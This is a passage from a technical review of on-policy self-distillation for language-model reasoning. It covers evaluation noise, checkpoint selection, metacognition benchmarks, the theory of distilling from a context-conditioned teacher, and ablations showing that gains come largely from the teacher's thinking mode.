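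A flat pass@k also isn't evidence against a metacognitive skill. A model that gets better at noticing its mistakes may not solve any problems it couldn't solve before, but it would fail less often on the ones it could, which would raise its average accuracy.

### Noise and the choice of checkpoint

Much of the evidence comes from mathematics contests with 30 questions, such as AIME, where each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that gets half of them right in a single attempt, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Repeating each question many times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but the model might still score higher or lower on a different 30 questions.

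Zhang, Chow and colleagues still got wide intervals after sampling 12 answers per question. A student trained by a teacher without a reference solution gained 8.2 points on AIME 2024 (interval 3.6 to 13.2) and 1.7 points on AIME 2025 (interval −1.9 to 5.4). The invented attributable gain of 4 points could easily go undetected on either test. Their estimate was more precise on their own test set of 384 problems, where the attributable gain from a polished solution was 1.3 points, plus or minus 1.1. But they compared six kinds of teacher context, so one of them was fairly likely to look good by chance, and the result was no longer significant after a standard correction for this.

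Results also vary between training runs. In one condition of *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, the AIME 2024 scores of four runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Comparing methods with a single run of each would be close to useless in that condition.

Researchers can also overestimate a model's ability by saving it at several points in training and reporting the checkpoint that scores best on the test. If ten checkpoints had the same ability and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be 4.6 points too high on average. Real checkpoints resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it can still be as large as the effects under study. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* reports the checkpoint with the best contest average for each method, which treats the methods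 alike but probably inflates all of their scores.

The choice of checkpoint matters even more when performance outside the training domain rises and then falls. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports that SDPO's accuracy on a separate set of graduate-level chemistry questions peaked early at 40.5 per cent and had dropped to 28.6 per cent by the end. The peak and the endpoint would support very different claims about transfer. Researchers should therefore choose the checkpoint by its score on problems outside the test set. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) describes choosing training settings in a similar way, using 200 validation problems that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. In a study of transfer, the validation problems should also come from outside the target domain, because otherwise the selection will favour checkpoints that happen to do well there.

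### Matching accuracy with behaviour

Even a large, reliable attributable gain wouldn't show that the student had learned to monitor itself, because better first answers can also raise accuracy, as they did in Kang and colleagues' study. So an experiment on technique must also measure what the student does.

A student that monitors its own reasoning should check its wrong steps more often than its right ones. Judges who don't know which student wrote a trace could label each step right or wrong, and the researchers could then compare how often the student checks each kind. A student that checks 60 per cent of its wrong steps and 20 per cent of its right ones is showing some monitoring, but a student that checks both at the same rate is not.

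Psychologists make a related distinction between sensitivity and calibration, which Liu and colleagues apply to language models. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while calibration is how well it matches the chance of being right. A model that gives every answer a 70 per cent chance of being right, and is right 70 per cent of the time, has good calibration but no sensitivity, because its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong. Some measures divide sensitivity by ability at the task, because a student that only gets better at algebra may otherwise appear to have become better at judging its own algebra.

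Planted errors give a more direct test. Researchers take a correct partial solution, change one line and let the student continue. They also give it the unchanged version, to see whether it "corrects" things that were right. A right answer doesn't show that the student noticed the error, because it may have ignored the changed line and solved the problem again from the beginning. For this reason, Qiu and Agarwal's four-stage audit of OPSD, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), tested recovery from errors separately from the ability to recognise them.

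The test prompts should leave out the technique, and some of the problems should not need it. If the technique is substituting answers back into the original equation, these problems could be linear equations, which can be solved by rearrangement without creating false roots. A student that substitutes its answers back mainly after squaring or combining logarithms has learned when the technique is useful as well as how to apply it.

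### MIRROR, a test of self-knowledge and its use

Some of these measurements already exist for models in general. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models from eight laboratories on about 250,000 question-and-format combinations. The benchmark has four levels: judging one's ability within a domain, applying that judgement to another domain, predicting success on tasks that combine two domains, and acting on the result. It measured confidence in five ways because a model might handle one format oddly. Models could bet points on an answer, decline to answer, pick an easier question or use a tool, and the fifth measure counted signs of hedging in free text.

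To test transfer, Wang gave 11 models about 150 tasks each that depended on a skill from another domain without saying so. For example, a model that is bad at arithmetic should be less confident about a task that turns out to need arithmetic. The index of transfer is a rank correlation between accuracy in the hidden domain and confidence on the task, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models scored between 0.019 and 0.175. Even these scores may overstate transfer, because the index ignores the sign of each correlation, so chance alone would give a positive score of around 0.07 with 150 independent tasks.

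On 112 tasks that each combined two of the eight domains, covering every pair, every model had average confidence above 73 per cent but accuracy below 54 per cent.

For the question of whether self-knowledge guides action, Wang used 597 tasks in which a model could proceed alone, use a tool or defer. The main measure was the share of task components in a model's weak domains where it went ahead alone and got the answer wrong:

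| Condition | Confident failures |
|---|---|
| No information about its own abilities | 60.0% |
| Its own scores in the prompt | 60.5% |
| Scores plus an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program makes the decision | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores had no effect, which fits the gap between monitoring and control that Cao and colleagues found with a different method. The final drop is less impressive than it looks, because tasks the program sends elsewhere can't count as confident failures, and nearly 39 per cent of those referrals were unnecessary. When Wang used the helper's actual success rate of about 50 per cent, overall success rose from 37.3 to 47.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only frontier proprietary model tested, and some headline figures differ between parts of the paper, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

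Wang didn't train any of these models, so the results don't show whether distillation can improve on what they could already do. But the instruction that lowered confident failures from 60.5 to 51.4 per cent could be used to steer a teacher. Researchers could distil the steered teacher into a student on tasks from a few domains, then remove the scores and the instruction and test whether the student defers more often in a domain where it is weak and that the distillation didn't cover.

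## The theoretical case for teaching a technique instead of an answer

The theoretical case concerns what a student can learn from a teacher whose prompt it never sees. It has four premises:

1. The student learns the average of what the teacher would predict under all the contexts it might have been given.
2. A reference solution changes with every problem, so the average loses much of its help. Memorising solutions recovers that help on the training problems but not on new ones.
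3. A technique instruction can be the same for every problem. There is then only one context to average over, and the student could match the teacher on new problems too.
4. A teacher that follows the technique is worth matching.

The mathematics supports the premises about averaging and matching well. Whether the teacher is worth matching depends on the technique and the model.

### Why the student learns an average

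Let s stand for everything the student sees, which is the problem and the text so far. The teacher also sees a context z and gives the next token a the probability p(a | s, z). The student's probability, q(a | s), can't depend on z. The average teacher is

$$\bar p(a\mid s)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,z)$$

Under forward KL, the student's expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\|\,q)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\|\,\bar p)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

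Each divergence is an average of log p − log q, and adding and subtracting log p̄ splits it into log p − log p̄ and log p̄ − log q. Training can change only the second part, which reaches zero when the student q equals the average teacher p̄. The first part averages to the mutual information between the context and the next token, meaning how much one reveals about the other. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the result in this form.

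Suppose the teacher sees one of two equally likely contexts, and the student sees neither. The teacher gives "check" a probability of 0.9 in the first context and 0.1 in the second. The student minimizes its average loss by giving "check" a probability of 0.5, so it is evenly split even though the teacher is nearly certain in either context. Its loss in each context is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the student used 0.9 instead, its loss would be zero in the first context and 1.76 nats in the second, an average of 0.88.

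Under reverse KL, which SDPO uses, the student instead learns the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. In the example, that is still 0.5. If the two teachers assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the student would learn 0.70 under forward KL and 0.75 under reverse KL. In both cases, some loss remains unless the teachers assign the same probabilities.

Real training differs from this picture because OPSD caps how much each vocabulary entry can add to the loss. When an entry hits the cap, the direct pull towards that token disappears. Hossain and colleagues found that the cap removed well over 90 per cent of the positive divergence in their runs. An OPSD student may therefore settle somewhere other than the average.

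### One solution per problem

Most datasets pair each problem with a single reference solution, so the problem determines the context and the student has nothing to average over. A student with enough capacity could match the teacher perfectly on the training set, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. It would have to know from the problem alone what the solution contains, either by working the solution out or by remembering it from an earlier pass through the data. The training loss is equally low in both cases, but memorising that −2 is wrong for √(x + 6) = x does not help the student solve √(3x − 2) = x.

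In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that training drifts towards memorising. Because the student can't see the solution, they treat it as uncertain and split each update into two parts. One moves the student towards the teacher's average over possible solutions, and the other is specific to the solution at hand. The solution-specific parts cancel on average, but training uses small batches, and their order affects its path. Once the student is close to the teacher's average, most of each update is solution-specific and pushes the student to link problems with their solutions. In their experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, OPSD's accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, and the student began citing a "reference solution" that it couldn't see.

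This evidence for memorisation is weaker than it looks. At the batch size they give, 100 steps cover about 25,600 of their 123,000 training problems, so the model probably saw each problem at most once. Any teacher with a solution in its prompt could also use the words "reference solution", so a student that had learned the average teacher exactly would write them too, even if it had memorised nothing. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that such leakage did not increase during training on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks. Memorisation is more plausible when training repeats a small set of problems many times, as in the LiveCodeBench rerun where SDPO's gains did not reach new problems.

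Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, borrow a rule from robotics: giving the teacher information hidden from the student is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees, and harmful if the student has to memorise it. In one of their examples, a driving program learned with access to the exact layout of the scene, and a second program learned to copy it using only a camera. This worked because the camera images showed most of the information the first program had. Applying the rule to language models, they rank a final answer alone as the riskiest context, followed by a worked solution, then plans and lists of criteria. They warn that the literature only partly supports this ranking.

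The rule is harder to apply in mathematics, where the answer follows from the problem. A good enough student could work out anything hidden from it, so what counts as hidden depends on the student's ability. Hossain and colleagues found that the content of the reference solution accounted for 30 per cent of the gap between teacher and student in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only 17 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter one, presumably because the larger model needed the solution less.

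### What a fixed instruction changes

If the teacher's prompt always contains the same sentence, "Put each candidate answer back into the original equation," then the sum over contexts has one term, the average teacher is the teacher itself, and the unavoidable loss is zero. If the teacher gives "check" a probability of 0.9 after a squaring step, the student can reach 0.9 as well. On a new problem, the teacher's prediction still depends only on the problem and the text so far, which are both in the student's input.

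Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that students can do this. They had Qwen3-8B extract general lessons from its own solutions, chose the list of lessons that helped most on validation problems, and distilled that list into the model. Accuracy on 1,000 test problems rose from 75.0 to 80.9 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for the original model with the list in its prompt. The training and test problems were all mathematics, so the result is evidence of transfer to new problems but not to new subjects.

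A student can also match its teacher's output without fully absorbing the instruction behind it. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the distilled context back into the student's prompt lowered accuracy in most settings and made some correct answers wrong. If the student had fully absorbed the context, restoring it should have been redundant.

A fixed instruction gives the teacher less help than a demonstration chosen for each request. Shenfeld and colleagues used demonstrations partly for this reason. They argue that a fixed prompt expresses one general tendency, while a demonstration shows what the particular task requires. Without information specific to the problem, a teacher may be only slightly better than its student.

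A worked solution may also convey technique along with the details that the student can't reconstruct. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a task that requires arithmetic in base 9. When the teacher was given only the final answer, students wrote less than 4 per cent of their calculations in base 9. When it was given the full reference solution, the share was 7 per cent with a frozen teacher and as high as 100 per cent when the teacher's weights followed the student's. An explicit technique instruction is meant to convey the method without the details that the student can't reconstruct.

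### When is a teacher worth matching?

A teacher instructed to write every solution in rhyme would be just as easy to match, but matching it would probably make the model worse. So the argument also needs a standard for what makes a good teacher. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* provides one by comparing distillation with reinforcement learning.

Take one problem, and let the reward R(y) be 1 if response y is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ideal teacher reweights the model's own responses:

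$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here π(y) is the model's current probability of writing y, Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and β controls the strength of the reweighting. If the model is right 20 per cent of the time and β is 1, the ideal teacher is right about 40 per cent of the time. The teacher leaves the relative probabilities of any two right responses unchanged. Of all possible teachers, it best balances a high expected reward against a small distance from the current model.

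The paper proves that a small training step towards this teacher changes the weights in the same direction as a small step of reinforcement learning. Write g = E[R ∇log π] for the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the weights. For reverse KL, the loss depends on log(π/π*), which equals log Z − R/β. The constant log Z drops out because E[∇log π] is zero, so the gradient of the loss is −g/β. For forward KL, the gradient is

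$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta}\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=-\frac{e^{1/\beta}-1}{Z}\,g$$

The last step holds because R is either 0 or 1, so e<sup>R/β</sup> equals 1 + (e<sup>1/β</sup> − 1)R, and the constant again drops out. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it moves along g in both cases.

The proof covers one problem at a time. Over many problems, reverse KL keeps the agreement because the factor 1/β is the same for every problem. Forward KL gives more weight to problems the model usually fails, because Z is smaller for those problems.

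How much self-distillation can raise the success rate therefore depends on how closely the steered teacher matches the ideal one. A teacher with a technique in its prompt gives more weight to responses that use the technique, whether or not they are right. In an invented example with a single problem, the technique teacher doubles the weight of every response that contains a check, while the ideal teacher doubles the weight of every right response.

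| Response | Model | Technique teacher | Ideal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, right | 15% | 25% | 21% |
| Checks, wrong | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Doesn't check, right | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| Doesn't check, wrong | 55% | 46% | 39% |
| All right responses | 40% | 46% | 57% |

The technique teacher helps here because responses with a check are right three times in four. Doubling their weight would not change the success rate if they were right only as often as the others, and would lower it if they were right less often. More generally, shifting the model's probabilities slightly towards a teacher's raises the success rate only if the responses the teacher favours tend to be right more often than the others.

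The table also shows that the ideal teacher is a questionable model for teaching checking, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a careful solution. A technique teacher is less accurate on this problem but checks more, which might help on other problems. A teacher's closeness to the ideal predicts immediate gains in accuracy, but the proof does not establish whether what the student learns transfers to other problems.

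Shenfeld and colleagues assume that a copy of the model with a demonstration in its prompt approximates the ideal teacher. They tested this by checking whether the copy succeeds and stays close to the original model. It succeeded on every request in their tool-use test and diverged from the original by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. They compared it with only one alternative, so it may not be as close as possible. Researchers have since compared the update directions directly and found a poor match for the teachers they tested.

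One reason to teach a technique is that a teacher given a demonstration favours responses that resemble it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that such a teacher can give different weights to two equally correct responses, which an ideal teacher would never do. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, self-distillation abandoned one group entirely because the group slightly more common at the start supplied more of the demonstrations. GRPO, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, kept both. A fixed technique instruction avoids this loop because it contains no demonstration, but it biases the teacher towards responses that visibly follow the instruction.

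A larger difference between teacher and student doesn't necessarily make the lesson more useful, either. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) points out that changing the teacher's context can change the direction of an update as well as its size. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) recommends reweighting the teacher's responses by a reward before the student imitates them. The reweighted target is never worse than the original teacher on the paper's measure, which combines reward with closeness to the teacher. In the table, reweighting would mean favouring the checks that lead to right answers over those that don't.

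### Can a self-teacher do more than elicit?

The teacher and the student have the same weights, so the model could already do anything the teacher does if given the right prompt. One could therefore object that self-distillation can only make the model use its existing abilities more often. The formula for the ideal teacher seems to support this objection, because reweighting cannot raise the probability of a response above zero if it starts at zero.

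*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability and the teacher is a sharpened version of the model, so no information comes from outside the model. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, squaring and rescaling them gives 69% and 31%. This helps if the more likely answer is right and hurts if it is wrong.

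The first of three replies is that elicitation may be enough. Models often monitor themselves without acting on the result, and the small models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied became more accurate when given an added instruction to reconsider. A student model that reconsidered at the right moments without being told would meet the standard for a metacognitive skill, even if it could already do every part of the behaviour.

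The line between a rare ability and a new one is also blurry. Language models give almost every response a nonzero probability. If a solution depends on ten good decisions, and the model makes each one 10 per cent of the time, it would find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If distillation raised each decision to 80 per cent, it would succeed about one time in nine. Each change is elicitation, but the combined ability would be new in practice. This requires the teacher to favour the right decision each time, and the student to reach the points where the decisions arise.

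Finally, a prompt can contain something that the model's weights don't. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained models on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that occurred after the model's training data ended, so a teacher with such an article in its prompt had information that the model lacked. An unfamiliar technique could also be new to the model, but "check your answer" is almost certainly in its training data. For common techniques, the objection that the teacher only elicits existing behaviour is probably correct, and the useful question is how widely that behaviour spreads.

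### Knowing when to use the technique

The averaging argument proves that a student could match a technique teacher on new problems, but not that training will find that student. Suppose all the training problems are equations with square roots. One student learns to check its answers by substitution whenever it sees a square root, and another learns to do so after any step that can introduce false roots. Both match the teacher in training, but only the second will catch the false root of ln x + ln(x − 1) = ln 2.

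Choosing the right technique also takes knowledge of the subject. A model must have learned that combining logarithms in an equation can introduce invalid solutions before it can identify when to check for them, and this fact about algebra is little help in chemistry. If most of the difficulty lies in learning such facts, there may be little general skill to transfer.

Pretraining may partly explain why a technique learned in one subject could help in another. A language model has already read a great deal of algebra and chemistry, so it may have the knowledge and lack only the tendency to use it. If so, putting the technique in the original model's prompt should raise its score in the new subject, and distillation only has to teach the model to use the technique without being prompted.

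Varied training data can also help. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes distilling a context through many questions as more robust than using only one. Covering several subjects would rule out shortcuts such as "check when there is a square root". The teacher's prompt could also list several techniques and let the teacher choose one for each problem. The list would be the same for every problem, so the student could still match the teacher, but it would also have to learn which technique to choose.

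### Habits that look like skills

An instruction that is always present may teach the student to use the technique all the time. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, explain why the training signal might encourage this. They add up, over a whole response, how much more probable the context makes each token. If the model's predictions with and without the context are consistent with each other, the total is

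$$\log\frac{P(z\mid x,y)}{P(z\mid x)}$$

This measures how much easier it is to guess the context z after seeing the response y. When the context is an instruction to check, a response scores well if a reader can tell the instruction was given. A response could therefore score well by repeating "let me check" after every line, without catching any errors. In one of their programming examples, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as high as the choice of algorithm.

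Shen and colleagues address this by having the teacher score the same response with a different problem in its prompt, then subtracting part of that score. This reduces the credit for tokens that would fit any problem and keeps most of the credit for tokens that depend on this one. With a technique teacher, the correction might discount an empty "let me check" but preserve a check that responds to a particular squaring step. Their experiments used test results and correct answers as the context, so whether the correction would work with techniques is an open question.

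A fixed instruction can still produce behaviour that varies with the problem. For example, the prompt could say, "If a step may have introduced false roots, substitute each candidate into the original equation." A teacher that follows this well will check after squaring but skip the check on simple linear equations, and a student that matches it will learn when to check as well as how. This requires the teacher to judge the condition correctly and the training set to include problems where the teacher skips the check. Without such problems, a student that always checks would match the teacher perfectly.

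## Experiments that change what the teacher is shown

OPSD's teacher sees a worked solution to the problem the student is attempting. Zhao and colleagues explain the method's gains by comparing the model to a person who gets stuck on a problem, reads the solution and works out why each step is valid. If they are right, a teacher with a less informative prompt should produce a worse student. Between August and October 2026, several groups tested this by replacing the solution with an outline, a short hint, a solution to another problem or nothing at all. The students often did as well, and sometimes better.

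### What OPSD achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems from OpenThoughts, a public collection with written solutions. The student trained for 100 steps, writing one attempt per problem of at most 1,024 tokens. For comparison, they ran GRPO for 500 steps with eight attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long. The table gives average accuracy on three competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

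| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The gain is clear for the smallest model and modest for the other two. The "best" columns overstate both methods' gains because they use whichever checkpoint scored highest on each competition. At step 100, the 4-billion-parameter model had gained only 0.2 points. The stronger result is that OPSD roughly matched GRPO while generating far less text.

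Fine-tuning on the same solutions made every model worse, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the solutions' concise style. This result fits their explanation, since it suggests that a model gains more from a teacher that has been shown a solution than from copying the solution. But the teacher had a second advantage, because it scored the student's attempts in thinking mode, while the student wrote them with thinking off. The teacher didn't write a reasoning trace, but the setting changes its prompt and so raises the probability it assigns to the kind of text that appears in a long private trace.

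In OPSD's measurements of the 8-billion-parameter model, the average divergence between teacher and student was 0.79 at words of reasoning style, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", but only 0.06 at mathematical words. OPSD caps each vocabulary entry's contribution to the divergence to stop the style words from dominating. The measurements cover only ten problems, but they raise the possibility that the student mainly learns to imitate a thinking-mode model's writing style.

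### An outline or a hint in place of the solution

*Is More Privileged Information Better?*, by a different team (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the idea of teaching from the solution but argues that a full solution contains too much. Its wording, order and arithmetic are specific to one problem, and the student can't reconstruct them. The paper's method, PS-OPSD (problem-space-guided OPSD), gives the teacher an outline with four parts: the starting state, the goal, the constraints and a path of steps. Each step lists an operation, when it is allowed, what it changes and the state it leads to. This way of describing problems goes back to work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in the 1970s.

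For √(x + 6) = x, such an outline might give the constraint that x can't be negative and then list three steps: square both sides, factorise, and test each root against the constraint. This would show the teacher why the root −2 fails without including a finished solution. The student's prompt and the loss stay the same as in OPSD.

PS-OPSD's average accuracy on the same three competitions was 43.1, 64.3 and 65.4 per cent at the three model sizes, compared with 41.1, 61.7 and 63.6 per cent for OPSD. These are averages over three training runs. Students trained with PS-OPSD also referred less often to a solution or hint that they couldn't see. Such references appeared in 0.5 per cent of their responses to training problems, compared with 3.0 per cent after OPSD, and in 0.4 per cent of their responses to new problems, compared with 2.2 per cent.

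Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested which features of the outline mattered by changing what the teacher was shown and training more students of the 4-billion-parameter model. Removing the headings and divisions lowered the average from 64.3 to 63.6, and putting the steps in an incoherent order lowered it to 62.2. Using an outline for another problem of similar type, difficulty and length lowered it to 61.8, the same as before any training. The teacher therefore seems to need a relevant, coherent outline.

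There are three reasons for caution:

- A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote the outlines. Some of the gain may come from its explanations, in which case the student is not learning only from a copy of itself.
- The researchers chose the checkpoints by their scores on the test competitions, separately for each competition. In another analysis they took the single best checkpoint of each method, and PS-OPSD's lead over OPSD became −0.7, 0.0 and 0.7 points at the three sizes.
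- OPSD itself did not improve the 4-billion-parameter model in these runs. An outline for the wrong problem was therefore no worse than a complete solution to the right one, which is hard to explain if relevance is what matters most.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* tests even more abstract hints. It compares five teachers. One sees the full solution, which averages 657 tokens, and one sees only the final answer. The other three each see a different short hint: one that names a strategy (about 39 tokens), one that describes the problem without mentioning a method (about 25), and one that gives only the type of problem (about 18).

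Over three training runs, students whose teachers saw only the type of problem, the shortest hint, beat students whose teachers saw the full solution by 1.0 point at 4 billion parameters and 0.5 points at 8 billion. Those figures use the best checkpoint for each competition. Averaging over all checkpoints, which avoids the bias from picking the best ones, gives gains of 1.0 and 0.6 points. At 1.7 billion parameters, the full solution worked as well or slightly better. In single runs, students whose teachers saw only the answer scored within 0.2 points of full-solution students for the two larger models, but 1.8 points lower for the smallest.

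A very large model wrote the main set of hints, but the general pattern held when Qwen3-8B wrote them. A label like "algebra, equation with a square root" gives almost no information about how to solve a problem, so the gains are hard to attribute to an understanding of the solution. All of these teachers ran in thinking mode while the student had thinking off, and the content of the teachers' prompts may have contributed very little.

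The named strategy is the closest of these contexts to a technique, although it differs from problem to problem, unlike a fixed list of techniques. Students whose teacher was shown the named strategy scored 3.1 points below those whose teacher was shown the full solution at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.6 above at 4 billion and 1.6 above at 8 billion. These results are consistent with small models being unable to carry out a strategy from its name alone, but each figure comes from one run.

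Students with higher scores did not reliably check their work more, either. A model judged the students' reasoning on AIME 2024, comparing the best short-hint student at each size with the full-solution student. The short-hint student backtracked more at 1.7 billion parameters but less at the two larger sizes, where short hints helped most. It made more explicit corrections than the full-solution student at the smallest size, about as many at the middle size and fewer at the largest.

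Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *STEPS*, give the teacher even less about the solution. An annotating model marks the important passages in an attempt and labels each one, for example "case split" or "missed case", and the teacher sees only the label. For the first 40 steps, the student trains with GRPO and also learns from the teacher at the marked passages. It then trains with GRPO alone. Across four mathematics tests and one science test, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.8 points higher than with GRPO throughout, or 1.9 points higher when it annotated its own attempts. A label like "case split" nearly names a technique, but the gain could also come from choosing the right passages or from stopping the distillation early.

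### A solution to a different problem

The outlines and hints all describe the current problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, removed this extra information. Their method, OP²SD (on-policy self-distillation from other problems), shows the teacher the current problem along with another problem and its solution. The prompt states that the example is neither a solution nor a hint for the current problem.

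The students' average accuracy over the three competitions matched or exceeded that of OPSD's students. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 36.9 per cent to 40.5 when the teacher saw the problem's own solution, and to 41.2 when it saw another problem's. Qwen3-8B's rose from 20.4 per cent to 31.1 and 41.4, respectively. Qwen3-8B started lower because the researchers trained and tested it with thinking off, whereas they used the original OPSD settings for Qwen3-1.7B.

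They then varied the example in Qwen3-4B, again with thinking off for both teacher and student. The averages over the three competitions were:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 18.7 |
| The problem's own solution (OPSD) | 23.1 |
| Solutions to various other problems (OP²SD) | 26.1 |
| One algebra solution, the same for every problem | 28.5 |
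| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6 |
| A longer version of the algebra solution | 26.0 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
| The correct final answer only | 15.3 |
| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |

Students whose teacher saw the algebra solution with an error, which leads to a wrong answer, did slightly better than those whose teacher saw the correct version. They can't have gained by learning sound algebra from the example. More likely, seeing a short, substantial piece of mathematics makes the teacher assign higher probability to a certain kind of response, and the student learns to write that way.

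A fixed example may also have done better than examples that changed each time because, like a fixed instruction, it is easier for the student to match. But the 1 + 1 example was fixed too, and the student trained using it produced responses that averaged 19,000 tokens and were almost always wrong.

The physics examples show that irrelevant text can do harm. Students trained with them scored below the starting model in all three competitions, often repeated themselves and were less reliable at giving an answer in the required form. The physics solutions came from another dataset and differed in other ways, so this isn't good evidence that the subject itself matters. Within mathematics, the subject made little difference. When the training and test problems were all algebra, students trained with geometry examples scored 59.1 per cent and those trained with algebra examples scored 57.4, and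 excluding one borderline problem reversed the order.

Ichihara and colleagues trained only one student for each condition, so small differences between the rows of the table mean little. In their control without any example, the teacher was given the same content as the student and had the same weights and mode, so training should have left the student unchanged. Instead, the student's accuracy fell to about 1 per cent. Some other difference in the set-up, or rounding errors that the training procedure magnified, may have caused the drop. This control therefore can't establish that a teacher needs an example.

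### No solution at all

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* describes the cleanest test of the two advantages, because it varies them separately. The student always wrote with thinking off. The teacher had thinking on or off, and its prompt contained the right solution, a solution to another problem or no solution. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three competitions over four training runs, using the best checkpoint for each kind of test.

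| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Tested with thinking on | Tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | – | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| On | The problem's own | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| On | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| On | Another problem's | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Off | The problem's own | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Off | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Off | Another problem's | 64.9 | 19.1 |

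With thinking off in the test, showing a thinking-mode teacher the solution reduced the student's gain from 25.3 points to 13.8. When the teacher had thinking off, the student gained almost nothing, whatever was in the prompt. With thinking on in the test, every student improved by one or two points, so we can't use those scores to choose between the explanations.

OPSD's prompt also advises the teacher to explore different approaches and to backtrack. In this experiment, the thinking-off teacher without a solution still received this advice, and its student reached only 20.4 per cent. The advice therefore did little on its own, at least in this wording.

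The pattern holds across model sizes. With the teacher's thinking mode on instead of off, the students' thinking-off accuracy was 7.6 points higher at 1.7 billion parameters, 22.9 at 4 billion, 17.3 at 8 billion and 28.9 at 14 billion. Showing the teacher a solution to a different problem instead of the right one changed the students' accuracy by 0.2 points or less in the three larger models. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct has no thinking switch, so its second teacher was a separately trained thinking model from the same family. The student gained 13.8 points when the thinking model was the teacher and 3.6 when the teacher was a copy of itself.

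The students' responses contain direct signs of what they learned. With thinking off, the prompt contains a thinking block that is already closed. Students of thinking-mode teachers still often reasoned at length in the first person, wrote a second closing marker and then gave a tidy solution, just as the model does with thinking on. The second marker appeared in up to 69.9 per cent of the students' responses, but never in those from the starting model or from models trained with GRPO.

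Showing the teacher a solution lowered accuracy by the same amount whether the solution was right or wrong, so the cause is probably something the two solutions have in common. A finished solution in the prompt may lead the teacher to predict more direct text, which would work against long reasoning. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-1.7B. When tested with thinking off, students whose teachers were given no reference scored 10.8 points higher than students whose teachers were given a full reasoning trace.

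The updates also barely depended on whether the teacher was shown the solution. The ablation study compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise accuracy on the test competitions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For Qwen3-8B with a thinking-mode teacher, the value was −0.160 with the solution and −0.157 without it. GRPO's was 0.118. Small steps of OPSD should therefore lower accuracy slightly, yet training made the students much more accurate with thinking off. The researchers attribute this improvement to the student adopting another style of response rather than producing its own best responses more often.

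In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion about thinking mode. The exception is a set of results from Ichihara and colleagues, who reported gains of 11 and 21 points for Qwen3-8B with thinking off for both teacher and student, where the ablation found almost no gain. The two teams used different prompts, and Ichihara and colleagues had one training run per condition, compared with four in the ablation. Neither difference obviously explains so large a gap.

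### Qiu and Agarwal's audit

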